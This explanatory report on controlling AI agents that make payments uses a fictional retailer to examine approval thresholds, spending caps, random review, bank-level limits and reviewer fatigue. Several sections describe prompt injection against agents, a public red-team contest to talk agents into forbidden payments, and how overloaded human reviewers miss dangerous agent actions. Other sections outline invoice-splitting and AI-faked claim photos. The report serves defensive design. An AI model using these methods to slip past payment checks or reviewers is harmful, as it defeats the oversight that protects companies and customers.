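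The closest parallel to a company's approval threshold comes from the Philippines, where the public works department limits the value of contracts that its offices may approve themselves. It introduced a limit of 150 million pesos in late 2022. Before then, between 2 and 20 contracts a year had budgets within 5% below that amount, according to Villamil and Kertész (2026), in *Recurrent losers*. The number rose to 91 in 2023, 408 in 2024 and 404 in the part of 2025 covered by the data, which end in October. Villamil and Kertész were looking for signs that firms had deliberately submitted losing bids. In 2023–2025, 20% of contracts in the markets with the densest suspicious patterns were just below an approval limit, compared with 10% in markets with none. Neither pattern proves wrongdoing in a particular contract.

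Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, also found bunching after a reform let public bodies choose who could bid below new limits. Studies differ on which public bodies do it. In Italy, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found it in administrations led by appointed officials but not in those led by elected ones, while in Colombia bodies under elected mayors and governors bunched more at the small-purchase limit. It is also unclear whether tighter limits would help. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, found substantial bunching in US federal contracts, but the contracts that received more scrutiny performed worse afterwards.

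Fennick can run a simple version of the Colombian test on its own records. Each month it counts the invoices between $2,717 and $2,860 (the last 5% below the threshold) and compares them with the bands on either side. The move from $5,000 to $2,860 is especially useful because if a cluster just below $5,000 fades and a new one forms just below $2,860, somebody knows the limit. They may have learned it without being told. Invoices that the agent approves alone get paid sooner than those that wait for a manager, so a supplier who sends enough invoices can work out the limit from the payment dates.

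### Small claims with invented evidence

Suppose Fennick refunds breakages under $100 based on a photograph, because return postage would cost too much. A shopper who wanted to cheat once needed a broken dish or some skill with editing software, but an image generator can now add a crack to a picture of an intact dish. *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a note from the law firm Debevoise, lists other payments that rest on pictures, including cheque deposits, expense claims and insurance payouts. *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat*, from SAS, which sells fraud-detection software, shows a small crack in a coffee table and a coffee stain on a chair, both fabricated and both the kind of damage that supports a small claim.

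Nobody has published a reliable count of such claims. VentaVid's *AI-Generated Insurance Fraud* (2026) reviewed 18 insurance markets and found no published dataset showing what share of claim photographs people had generated or altered. VentaVid is itself a vendor, but its findings don't support the industry's sales material. It found no data behind the popular assertion that 20–30% of insurance claims contain AI-altered media, and it traced a "300% rise in deepfake claims" to an Allianz UK figure about ordinary photo-editing apps. The best measurement it found covers reused photographs rather than fake ones. In a 2023 study of 768,000 claim images by the data company Verisk, 0.26% were duplicates and one photograph appeared in 44 claims.

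Insurers publish totals for all the fraud they detect, and news stories about AI often cite them. eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026) reports that Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233 million in 2025, figures that come from Aviva's own analysis (Aviva, 2026). The average is about £12,700 a claim, so the total is little help in estimating fraud in amounts small enough to escape review. On AI-generated images, Insurance Times' *We work tirelessly to root out fraud and stop it* reports only that Aviva sees a growing number.

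Autotrade.ie's *AI being used for fraudulent vehicle insurance claims* reports that Admiral, another British insurer, detected £86.8 million of fraudulent claims in 2025, 71% more than in 2024. One method was to edit a new number plate onto a photograph of a damaged car and claim for it twice. A rise in detected fraud can mean more fraud or better detection, and insurers have a reason to publicise the fraud they catch because the news may deter others.

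Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026) reports that 55% of Gen Z consumers and 49% of millennials said there was at least some chance they would bend the rules by slightly altering a picture or document for an insurance claim, compared with 12% of baby boomers. The survey covered 1,000 US consumers, according to Risk & Insurance's *Younger Consumers More Willing to Alter Insurance Claim Photos* (2026). Verisk sells tools for detecting such edits, and people's answers to a hypothetical question are a weak guide to what they submit.

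It is even less certain whether claimants aim for the review limit. An industry article, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race*, asserts that fraudsters know where insurers set it, and gives a $4,999 claim on a policy capped at $5,000 as a warning sign. The article provides no data, and its example concerns the most the policy will pay, not the amount that triggers a review. The procurement studies are better evidence that people respond to limits, though they studied officials and contractors, not claimants. Claimants can find out some of the limits, since Allianz has published its AUD 500 limit for spoiled-food claims.

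### Caps on running totals

Fennick caps total payments to each supplier at $20,000 a week. This stops the eighth $2,800 invoice, but a forger could still take $19,600 a week with the first seven. The cap is only useful if it is close to what the supplier normally bills, and $20,000 is far too high for one that invoices about $3,000 a week. A lower cap causes more interruptions, because a supplier with an unusually good week has to wait for a person to approve the payment.

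A cap on each payee would not stop the larger retailer's overpayments, because the extra $40 went to thousands of different shoppers. The retailer needs a cap on the agent's total refunds. A normal day's refunds come to $180,000, so suppose the retailer sets a daily cap 30% higher, at $234,000. With the fault, the average refund is $100 and the agent reaches the cap after 2,340 refunds, having overpaid $93,600. If the cap resets at midnight and nobody asks why the agent reached it, the retailer loses another $93,600 the next day. A smaller fault that overpaid each refund by $15 would cost $45,000 a day without triggering the cap, because the daily total would be only $225,000. If the cap is set high enough for the January returns season, even larger overpayments could stay under it in June.

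The period matters too. If Fennick's week runs from Monday to Sunday, the agent can pay one supplier $20,000 on Sunday evening and another $20,000 on Monday morning. A rolling cap, which counts all payments made in the previous seven days, prevents this.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes payment controls that limit each payment an agent makes and its total spending over the last 24 hours, the last seven days and the month. If the agent creates helper agents, the software charges their spending to the parent agent's budget as well, so creating helpers doesn't raise the cap. The software keeps separate totals for each currency and doesn't convert between them. At Fennick, the agent could therefore use up its dollar cap and then its euro cap with the same Italian factory. The software also allows a payment if any one of the agent's active policies permits it, so a single loose policy can override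 several strict ones.

A cap on payments to each payee depends on knowing who the payee is. Villamil and Kertész describe nine Philippine contractors that journalists linked to one family through ownership or management. Separate caps for nine such firms would allow nine times the intended total. Grouping suppliers by bank account, address and owner helps, but somebody has to research those links and keep the records up to date.

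A running total must also include payments that haven't settled. Fennick's ACH payments take a day or two to settle, so if the software counts only settled ones, ten invoices for $2,800 that arrive on Monday morning all appear to be within the cap, and the agent pays $28,000. Counting each payment at release is better but can still fail when two copies of the agent work at once. If the supplier has already received $16,800 this week, each copy can read that figure, add its own $2,800 to get $19,600, and pay, which brings the total to $22,400.

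Wang's solution is to check the cap and reserve the money in a single step, before handling any other request. With $19,600 already committed, the second copy has to stop. The software cancels a reservation only if the payment was never sent, because a signed payment that seems to have failed may still go through. But stuck payments use up part of the cap until someone sorts them out, and some correct payments have to wait.

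Wang acknowledges that an agent can still spend its whole remaining daily budget within seconds, and that compromised agents on both sides of a deal can collude on agreements that break their owners' policies. A person who receives too many approval requests, such as 50 in half an hour, may also stop reading them carefully. The paper sets a target of automatically blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments while holding up no more than 5% of legitimate ones, a hypothesis that has yet to be tested.

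### Duplicate checks and automatic stops

Chen and colleagues recommend checking receipts and listed prices before an agent pays. In their benchmark, those two checks address the main fault in 110 of the 175 failed runs, although some of those runs might have failed for another reason.

The hard part of a duplicate check is deciding what counts as the same payment. If the software looks for an identical supplier, amount and invoice number, a supplier who resubmits an invoice with a letter added to the number gets paid twice. If it looks only at supplier and amount, it flags the rent every month. Suppose a looser check at Fennick flags 1% of its 10,000 small payments. Reviewing those 100 payments costs $600 a month, a quarter of the $2,400 that a duplicate check might save. Comparing photographs with those in earlier claims can find the picture that turned up 44 times, but a newly generated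 image has no earlier copy to match.

None of this would have caught the faulty refund rule, since each shopper received only one refund. A check that no refund exceeds what the shopper paid would have caught it immediately. Companies can add many such checks with little effort, but someone has to anticipate each fault.

An automatic stop needs less foresight because it pauses the agent whenever the agent's activity departs from the usual pattern, whatever the reason. Its effectiveness depends on what it measures. The larger retailer issued its normal 3,000 refunds on each of the four bad days, so a stop based on the number of refunds would never have triggered. A stop based on the average amount would detect the problem much better. If individual refunds vary with a standard deviation of $60, the average of 300 refunds has a standard error of $60/√300, or about $3.50. A $40 jump in the average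 is more than eleven times that, so the stop could trigger within the first 300 refunds, about a tenth of a day's work, after an overpayment of no more than $12,000.

If the fault affects only one refund in twenty, the average refund rises by $2. Even over a full day's 3,000 refunds, that is less than twice the standard error of $1.10, and ordinary variation can produce a rise that large. The retailer loses $6,000 a day and the stop doesn't trigger. Setting it to trigger on such small changes would cause frequent false alarms. Each one would delay refunds that customers are owed, and a big sale or a product recall would trigger the stop when the most customers are waiting.

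### Random review below the threshold

Fennick can also send a random selection of small payments to a reviewer before release. None of these reviews pays for itself under the break-even formula, but the formula does not count all their benefits. They reveal repeated faults early, keep the estimate of the error rate up to date, and mean that a person might check a payment of any size.

Suppose Fennick reviews about 200 of its 10,000 small payments a month, at a cost of $1,200. It could give every payment the same 2% chance of review, or make the chance proportional to the amount. The payments total $4 million, so one review for every $20,000 gives a $100 payment a 0.5% chance, a $400 payment 2% and a $2,800 payment 14%. The table shows the chance that a reviewer sees at least one part of an $8,400 payment that someone has split.

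| How the $8,400 is divided | Equal chance for every payment | Chance weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|
| 3 payments of $2,800 | 6% | 36% |
| 12 payments of $700 | 22% | 35% |
| 84 payments of $100 | 82% | 34% |

If every payment below the threshold has the same chance of review, someone splitting up a payment can best avoid review by using a few large parts just below the threshold, which is where the procurement studies found people bunching. If the chance is weighted by amount, the number of parts makes almost no difference. Under that weighting, someone who tries a single $2,800 forgery every month has an 84% chance of having at least one reviewed within a year, though the reviewer may miss it. Because the weighting over-represents large payments, Fennick should count each reviewed payment in inverse proportion to its chance of selection when it estimates its error rate from these reviews.

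Random review can also find the refund fault that the automatic stop missed. The larger retailer could review 30 refunds a day, which costs $180. If a fault affects one refund in twenty and reviewers catch 70% of errors, they have a 66% chance of finding it on the first day and an 88% chance by the end of the second. The reviewer who finds it then has to check whether other refunds have the same problem, because correcting that one refund saves only $40.

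A convincing fake photograph gets past this check as well, because a second look adds little. VentaVid cites a survey of 300 US claims professionals in which only 32% were very confident they could recognise a deepfake. Fennick could ask for the pieces from a few randomly chosen breakages and pay the postage. But an honest shopper may already have thrown them away, and Fennick would then be wrong to withhold the money.

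## Where the limit is enforced

Thresholds, caps and allowlists only help if something enforces them before a payment goes through. Fennick can write its $2,860 threshold into the agent's instructions, or rely on the model's trained tendency to ask before spending money. It can also put a fixed check in the software between the agent and the bank, or have the bank refuse the payment. These options differ greatly in reliability.

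| Where the limit sits | What goes in | What it checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | A written rule, mixed with everything else the model reads | Nothing separate from the model's own decision | The model misapplies the rule or follows other text instead |
| Model's habit of asking | The planned action, as the model interprets it | Whether the action looks like one that needs consent | The model doesn't recognise such an action, or a new version asks less often |
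| Fixed software check | The payment request: payee, account, amount | Each field against written rules | The rules are wrong or too loose, or some payments don't pass through the check |
| Card, token or bank account | The payment as it reaches the bank or card network | Funds available, spending limits, permitted payees | The restriction can't distinguish a right payment from a wrong one of the same size |

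### Limits written as instructions

Someone at Fennick can tell the agent to ask the finance manager before paying any invoice above $2,860, and the agent will usually do so. The instruction takes a minute to write and needs no programming, but only the model enforces it. The model works out its next step from the rule, invoices, emails and delivery records together. It may apply the rule correctly to fifty invoices and then treat the manager's approval of one instalment as covering the next.

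Text from outside the company can also lead the model away from its instructions. In a prompt injection, someone plants text in an email, document or web page so that a model reading it will act on it. Developers train models to put their operator's instructions ahead of anything they read, and this usually works. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes a test against known attacks that arrive through connected services such as email. GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 out of 1, lower than the older GPT-5.4 Thinking, which scored 0.998. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the test attacks came from the same data as the model's training, so even the higher score doesn't show how the model would handle new attacks.

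More recent models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July. But a company that relies on an instruction has to test each new model to see how reliably it follows the instruction.

Instructions can express rules that are hard to program, such as asking a person whenever an invoice seems odd. Fennick loses little by giving its agent a rule like that, as long as something other than the instructions enforces the $2,860 limit.

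### How often models ask before they pay

Developers also train models to ask for confirmation before certain actions, even if the company using the model has no rule requiring it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, lists confirmation prompts before critical actions among the safeguards for Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI reported that a later version asked for confirmation in 94% of test cases, up from 92%, and before every financial transaction in the test.

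ChatGPT agent followed in July 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the agent asked for confirmation in 91.0% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The agent asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications.

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test in March 2026, so later results aren't comparable with those from 2025. The table uses the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

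| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | Confirmations in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 99% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 93% |

These rates are high, and models ask more reliably about money than about other things. But OpenAI doesn't give the number of transactions in the test, so it is hard to know how much the difference between 100% and 98% means. If a model asked before each of 100 test purchases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of thumb Fennick uses for clean samples.

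Suppose Fennick relied on a model that requests approval 98% of the time when it should. Of the 200 invoices a month above the threshold, the agent would pay four without approval, worth about $36,000 in total. If those four were a random selection, the missing reviews would cost Fennick only about $76 a month in losses that a reviewer would have prevented. But the failures may not be random. Fennick expects about one wrong invoice a month above the threshold, and whatever makes that invoice wrong may also lead the agent to treat it as routine and pay it without approval. Fennick would then lose the entire $3,780 a month that its reviewers save, even though the agent still requested approval for nearly every payment above the threshold. Fennick needs to know how often the agent requests approval when the payment is wrong, which an overall confirmation rate doesn't measure.

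OpenAI's tests also cover computer use, in which the model operates a browser or desktop program as a person would. Purchases made this way tend to end at a recognisable checkout page, but Fennick's agent sends payment requests straight to a bank connection, so the rates from those tests may not apply to it.

Whether a model asks for confirmation now depends partly on its instructions. Before GPT-5.4, OpenAI trained a single confirmation policy into the model. Since March 2026, it has trained models to follow a written policy supplied with each task, and developers can change parts of that policy. OpenAI can also correct a faulty policy quickly without retraining the model. *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents the change as a way for developers to suit different levels of risk tolerance. A company that buys its agent from a vendor should therefore ask which confirmation policy the vendor chose,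 because the published rates may apply to a stricter one.

Asking for confirmation too often is also a fault. An agent that asked before every click would score 100% on a test that counts only missed confirmations. OpenAI separately tracks how often its models request unnecessary confirmations in ordinary chats. Any developer has to trade missed confirmations against unnecessary ones, and may balance them differently in the next version.

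An agent's refusal rate can also change between versions. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse high-stakes financial tasks such as transfers between accounts. OpenAI reports that the agent refused 89% of these tasks in a test, compared with 92% and 98% for the two earlier versions of Operator. A company that replaced Operator with ChatGPT agent would have had a weaker safeguard without changing any of its own settings.

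OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorised transactions in realistic tests, but its overview gives no rate. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* recommends that developers using GPT-5.4 to operate a computer run it in an isolated browser or virtual machine and keep a human in the loop for high-impact actions.

Without a gate, a model's own caution can fail quite often. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, for example, agents paid twice for the same data.

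### A fixed check between the model and the bank

An agent built on a language model can only request a payment. It produces a structured request that names a payee, an account and an amount, and other software carries the request out. A fixed check between the two compares each field with written rules, then allows the payment, refuses it or holds it for approval. The same request under the same rules always gets the same result. The check reads neither the invoice nor the agent's reasoning, so a persuasive document can't change the rules.

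*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested how much difference such a check makes. Between March and August 2026, members of the public competed for a $6,500 prize pool by trying to talk an AI agent at a simulated bank into making payments it shouldn't. Uchibeke then replayed their 4,371 attempts against 14 models from eight developers. In one condition, the software carried out whatever payment the model requested, while in the other, a fixed check first compared each request with the rules. The models, instructions and payment tool were the same in both.

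The main results come from three set-ups in which the agent could pay only recipients on an allowlist. The maximum payment was $2,500, $500 or $1,000, depending on the set-up. Each evaluation in the table is one competitor's attempt replayed against one model.

| | Model alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 76,842 | 69,297 |
| The model requested a payment | 28,543 | 25,527 |
| A payment went through | 28,521 | 25,370 |
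| A payment reached a forbidden recipient | 140 | 0 |

There are fewer evaluations with the check, mainly because Uchibeke didn't complete every replay for three of the models, but that doesn't explain the result. In the 68,970 cases that match exactly across the two conditions, forbidden recipients received payments in 105 without the check and none with it. The models requested payments about equally often in both conditions, so the check didn't work by making them more cautious.

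Counting competitors' sessions is more informative than counting evaluations, because evaluations that replay one competitor's messages are closely related. On their own, the models failed in 0.18% of evaluations, which looks low for a contest that paid people to cause failures, but forbidden payments came from 24 of the 790 sessions, or 3%. A single session accounted for 67 of the 140 forbidden payments, so a few more inventive competitors could have raised the total a lot. With the check, none of the 790 sessions succeeded, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at 3/790, or about 0.4% of sessions.

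A program that compares a payee with a list should refuse every payee who isn't on it, so the design nearly guarantees the zero. The experiment mainly shows that the check worked as intended while thousands of other payments went through. That is still useful, because software often doesn't work as designed.

Uchibeke founded the company that develops the check, and designed, ran and analysed the benchmark. The scoring depends only on where the money went, which leaves little room for favourable judgments, and most of the data is public, so others can recalculate the main figures. The published account includes no independent repeat of the test, and Uchibeke didn't complete a planned comparison with human ratings. In one of the three set-ups, the check was stricter than the company's published rules.

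The check confirmed that each payment it allowed went to an approved payee and was within the limits, but it could not determine whether the payee was owed the money. Competitors trying to extract money wrote every message in the test, and 25,370 evaluations ended in a payment to a permitted recipient. Nobody judged whether those payments were legitimate. Many may have been, because in the set-up with the $1,000 maximum, the agent was instructed to pay its one listed recipient when a request carried the right documentation. In that set-up, 809 of the 1,293 attempts led all 14 models to pay.

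Fennick's check would have the same blind spot. If a supplier on the allowlist bills for 300 pans and delivers 280, a request to pay the full $8,400 breaks no rule about payees. The approval threshold would hold that request for the finance manager, but a similar overcharge on a $2,000 invoice would go through. Fennick can add a rule that compares each payment with the purchase order and the warehouse count, so that software can check this part of a payment's legitimacy. A rule about the quality of the pans would be harder to write.

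How much the check blocks also depends on its rules. In a separate set-up that let the agent pay anyone up to $50,000, the check allowed 1,912 of 1,928 requests. In another that permitted no payments, it refused all 9,385 requests, and the models often tried again. Uchibeke had told the models to call the payment tool in that case, so the repeated attempts don't prove that an ordinary agent would persist. Still, a company could pause the agent and alert someone after several refusals in a row.

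In the three allowlist set-ups, the check allowed 25,453 of 25,640 requests (99.3%) and refused most of the rest because of the recipient. But the test included no ordinary customers or suppliers, so it can't show how many proper payments the check would block. The check adds little delay, since Uchibeke reports a median of 53 milliseconds for it in an earlier paper.

Five of the 14 models never paid a forbidden recipient, even without the check. Uchibeke argues against choosing one of those models and skipping the extra software, because the evidence for each model is thin and the same models readily made other payments. The shifts between versions in OpenAI's tests are another reason for caution.

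Another part of the experiment suggests that a second language model is a poor substitute for the fixed check, which reads the payee's account number and doesn't have to interpret a conversation. Two models read the evaluation transcripts and tried to identify the payments that broke the rules. One found 99.1% of them, while the other found only 64.4%.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) reach a similar position by argument in *AI-GRACE*, a proposed method for deciding what an agent may do. They recommend enforcing important prohibitions, where feasible, in a way that doesn't depend on how the agent interprets them. They also want companies to specify in advance how each control behaves when it fails. If Fennick's check goes down for an hour, for example, payments should wait until it is back, because suppliers can tolerate the delay and an hour of unchecked payments could be expensive. Cuneo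 and colleagues illustrate the method with a fictional bank and have not yet tested whether it improves decisions in practice.

### Limits built into the card, token or account

A restriction at the bank or card network holds even when Fennick's own software is faulty, because a different organisation enforces it. The simplest version is a separate bank account for the agent with no overdraft. Fennick's 10,000 small payments come to about $4 million a month, or roughly $133,000 a day. If Fennick tops up the agent's account to $150,000 each morning, the agent can't lose more than that in a day, whatever goes wrong with the model or the check. The bank checks only that the money is there, so the full $150,000 could still go to one fraudster instead of 375 suppliers and shoppers.

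Cards allow finer restrictions through payment tokens, which are substitute card numbers that a network can restrict to a particular use. Mastercard Agent Pay issues tokens to AI agents and limits what each agent may do with them, according to *SoK*, a survey by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) of how agents can pay one another. The network authorises every payment separately, which Zhang and colleagues regard as a drawback for agents that make a stream of tiny payments, since each one carries the cost of a new authorisation. Separate authorisation is an advantage for a company that pays 2,000 invoices a month.

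Most of the survey concerns blockchains, shared digital ledgers that record transfers without a central bank. The owner of the money can write a limit into the asset, the wallet or a program that stands between the agent and the funds. A basic limit, called an allowance, lets an agent spend up to a fixed amount of the owner's money. More elaborate wallets check running totals, the rate of spending or the agent's current task before they approve a transfer.

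The problems Zhang and colleagues identify include misuse under valid authorisation, where a payment satisfies every limit but isn't what the owner wanted. Moving a limit from Fennick's software to a bank or blockchain makes the limit harder to break but doesn't solve this problem. The move can even make the problem worse, because the bank doesn't have the purchase order to check the payment against.

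It therefore makes sense for Fennick to divide the work. The bank can enforce the $50,000 hard limit and keep payments within the balance of the agent's account, since neither requires knowledge of the business. The fixed check can handle the approval threshold, the allowlist and the comparison with orders and deliveries. Written instructions can cover cases that call for judgment. It helps if the model also asks before it pays, but Fennick shouldn't rely on that.

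### What an approval has to specify

Holding a payment for approval achieves little if the payment can change afterwards. In the earlier example, Fennick's finance manager approved $7,840 for the pans and the agent released $8,400. The approval gate worked and the manager made no mistake, but the agent could still release a different amount after she approved the payment. Fennick needs her approval to apply only to the payment she saw.

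| Field | What the manager approves | Why a change matters |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The pan supplier, by its number in Fennick's records | Two suppliers may have similar names |
| Account | One bank account | The right name with the wrong account sends the money elsewhere |
| Amount | 7,840.00 | The invoice still says 8,400 |
| Currency | US dollars | 7,840 euros is a different sum |
| Payment date | 14 May | Early payment leaves less time to find a mistake |
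| Expiry of the approval | End of 15 May | The supplier may take the goods back or issue a credit |

The software can enforce this by fixing these details before it asks for approval. It then calculates a fingerprint from them, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. The manager sees the fixed details, and the software stores her decision with the fingerprint. Just before sending the payment, the software recalculates the fingerprint from the payment's current details. If the two fingerprints match and the approval hasn't expired, the software sends the payment and marks the approval as used. If anything differs, the approval is void and the payment returns to the manager.

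The manager has to see the actual payment details, not just the agent's summary of them. An agent that has confused two suppliers will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so the summary may look reasonable. It can still help the manager understand why the agent proposed the payment, so it should appear beside the payee, account and amount in the instruction sent to the bank.

EU rules on strong customer authentication already require the code that authorises a remote payment to be specific to its amount and payee, and changing either one invalidates the code. Fennick's version adds fields because someone may approve an invoice days before the payment goes out, while a shopper usually authorises a purchase on the spot.

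Even a $10 drop in the amount should void an approval, because a lower amount can mean that the supplier has issued a credit or that some goods never arrived, and the manager might then want to hold the rest. If the rule let some changes through, someone other than the agent would have to decide which ones are harmless. If 10 of Fennick's 200 approvals a month need a second look, the extra reviews cost $60, far less than the $560 overpayment on the pans.

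Deciding when an approval should expire is harder. Fennick often receives an invoice three weeks before it is due. If the manager approves it on the first day and the approval lasts only two days, she will have to approve it again. If the approval lasts three weeks, it may still authorise payment for an order that Fennick has since cancelled. The simplest solution is to ask her shortly before the payment is released, when the delivery records are complete.

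Marking an approval as used also prevents duplicate payments. Suppose the bank's connection drops just after the agent sends the $7,840, and no confirmation comes back. The agent may reasonably try again, and if the approval still counted, the supplier could be paid twice. Cuneo and colleagues include safe retries in their list of things to review before deployment. They also recommend that a company's records distinguish attempted payments from completed ones, and keep the agent's own account of events separate from the record of what the system did. In this case, Fennick would check the bank's record before allowing a second attempt.

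All of this depends on knowing that the approval came from the manager, so it must travel by a channel the agent cannot use. The agent may ask for approval, but it must not hold any login, key or permission that can grant it. For example, Fennick's manager could approve payments in a separate app on her own phone, which sends her decision directly to the fixed check. An approval that reaches the check through the agent is only the agent's report that someone agreed, and even an honest agent can misread a reply such as "fine, once the last 20 pans arrive".

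The agent also shouldn't be able to change the rules themselves. If it could raise its own threshold or add a supplier to the allowlist, each payment might pass the check even though the limit no longer restricted the agent. Fennick should let the agent propose such changes but have a person make them through an account the agent can't access.

### Records of what a customer allowed

Payment companies face a similar problem when shoppers send agents to buy things for them. The shopper may be asleep when the agent finds the right product, so the companies need a record of what the shopper allowed in advance.

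Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses digitally signed records called mandates. In the version that Google announced in September 2025, an intent mandate sets out what an agent may buy while the customer is away, and a cart mandate records the customer's agreement to buy particular items at a particular price. The cart mandate is close to human sign-off. An intent mandate is more like the finance director's approval of a written policy, because it can limit what the agent buys but nobody has agreed to the resulting purchase.

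American Express announced its own scheme in April 2026. It centers on what the company calls authenticated purchase intent, a structured, customer-approved record of what an agent may do. Musat (2026) lists the supporting services in the trade publication The Paypers. Developers register their agents so that only verified ones can make purchases, and customers enable their cards for use by agents. The agent pays with a restricted token instead of the card number, and can pass along the contents of the shopping cart.

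American Express records both the customer's intent and the cart, so it can compare what the customer asked for with what the agent bought. If a customer authorised one blender and the agent ordered two, the record should show that the agent made the mistake. It is unusually well placed to make this comparison because it issues cards, runs the network and handles payments for merchants. In most card schemes, several companies each hold part of that information. American Express says it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by agent errors, but at the end of April it had not published the eligibility conditions. It treats purchases by a compromised agent as fraud.

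A record can settle only the questions it covers. PYMNTS gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000. The agent can choose the airline, accept a nonrefundable fare, add travel insurance and divide the cost among several charges, all within the budget. If the traveller later has to cancel, the $3,000 limit doesn't show whether they agreed to a nonrefundable fare.

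The Legal Context Protocol, which PYMNTS describes, is meant to fill this gap by recording the terms the merchant offered and those the agent accepted. It also blocks high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them. This would catch the nonrefundable fare only if the threshold were low enough, since a $400 ticket from a well-known airline is neither expensive nor unfamiliar. The traveller could require the agent to ask before accepting any nonrefundable fare. But they would have to think of this before the agent started shopping, and each added condition brings back some of the interruptions they were using the agent to avoid.

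## How well people catch errors when they sign off payments

An approval gate protects Fennick only if the reviewer notices when a payment is wrong. The threshold formula assumes that reviewers catch 70% of wrong payments, but nobody at Fennick has tested that. The true figure depends partly on things the company controls, such as how many requests it sends each reviewer and what information it shows them.

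### Rare errors

Fennick's finance manager signs off about 200 invoices a month, and about one is wrong. She could approve every invoice unread and be right about 99.5% of the time. Little would alert her that she had stopped checking, because the payments would still go out on time.

People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the evidence for it from baggage screening and mammography. About 3 to 5 in every 1,000 breast cancer screening cases are cancers, which is close to Fennick's assumed rate of 5 wrong payments per 1,000.

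Unlike a radiologist, who looks at the X-ray itself, Fennick's manager may see only the agent's conclusion: a supplier's name, an amount, and a statement that the invoice matches the order and the delivery. If the agent misread the warehouse count as 300 pans instead of 280, it will still report a match. To find the mistake, she has to open the warehouse record, and after a few hundred correct matches she has little reason to do so.

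This is one form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output instead of checking it. Multitasking makes it worse. Cymek cites a study in which people working with a machine caught fewer of its errors when they had several tasks to do at once, as finance managers usually do.

### Adding a second checker

If one reviewer catches 70% of wrong payments, a second who works independently should catch 70% of the remaining 30%, for a combined rate of 91%. A third would raise it to 97.3%. Even if the reviewers are independent, a second review at $6 is worth its cost only for invoices above about $9,500, because the first reviewer has already caught most of the errors.

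Two reviewers are seldom independent. Each knows about the other, and people often put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. In experiments based on a chemical plant, each person cross-checked fewer automated decisions when working in a pair. In one experiment, the two people together checked no more decisions than one person working alone.

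Cymek tested people who check one after the other, as a preparer and an approver do. In each of two experiments, about 20 people searched simulated mammograms alone for rare targets, while 40 worked in pairs, one inspecting the images after the other. In the first experiment, the second inspector couldn't see what the first had marked. Cymek found no sign of loafing, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms.

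In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw the first inspectors' marks and spent significantly less time searching. They found about as many targets as the first inspectors and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still found more targets than people working alone, so a second check helped in both experiments. But these were small laboratory groups looking at images, so the size of the benefit may differ for invoices.

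Cymek also describes an earlier experiment, closer to clerical work, in which people checked a document for errors. When a highly reliable person had already reviewed the document, the second reviewer spent less time on it and missed more errors. This didn't happen when the first reviewer was less reliable.

If people respond to software in the same way, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors as the agent improves. Suppose an update halves the agent's error rate to 0.25%, and the finance manager becomes less careful and catches only 35% of the wrong payments. Fennick's expected loss on a reviewed $9,000 invoice would still rise, from $8.10 to $8.78.

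### A simulation of a tired reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens when a company sends more and more decisions to the same person. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as deleting files or deploying new software. Turan classed 83 of them as dangerous, meaning they needed approval or should never happen. A language model scored each action for risk, and any action above a chosen cut-off went to a simulated reviewer.

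The reviewer is perfect up to a set number of cases and then tires. If C is that capacity and ℓ is the number of cases reviewed so far, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each case beyond the reviewer's capacity lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions at the 30th case, 50% at the 50th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

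| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent for review at the best setting | Dangerous actions let through at that setting | Dangerous actions let through if all go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cases | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 cases | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 cases | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 who is sent all 125 actions lets through 57% of the dangerous ones. If the reviewer is sent only 80 actions (64%), 42% of the dangerous ones get through, including those nobody reviewed. The reviewer misses fewer because a smaller caseload is less tiring.

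No people took part in Turan's modelling, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The size of the effect is also a poor guide to payments, because two-thirds of the actions in Turan's model were dangerous, compared with 0.5% of Fennick's payments. The model also leaves out the mistakes real reviewers make when fresh and their recovery overnight.

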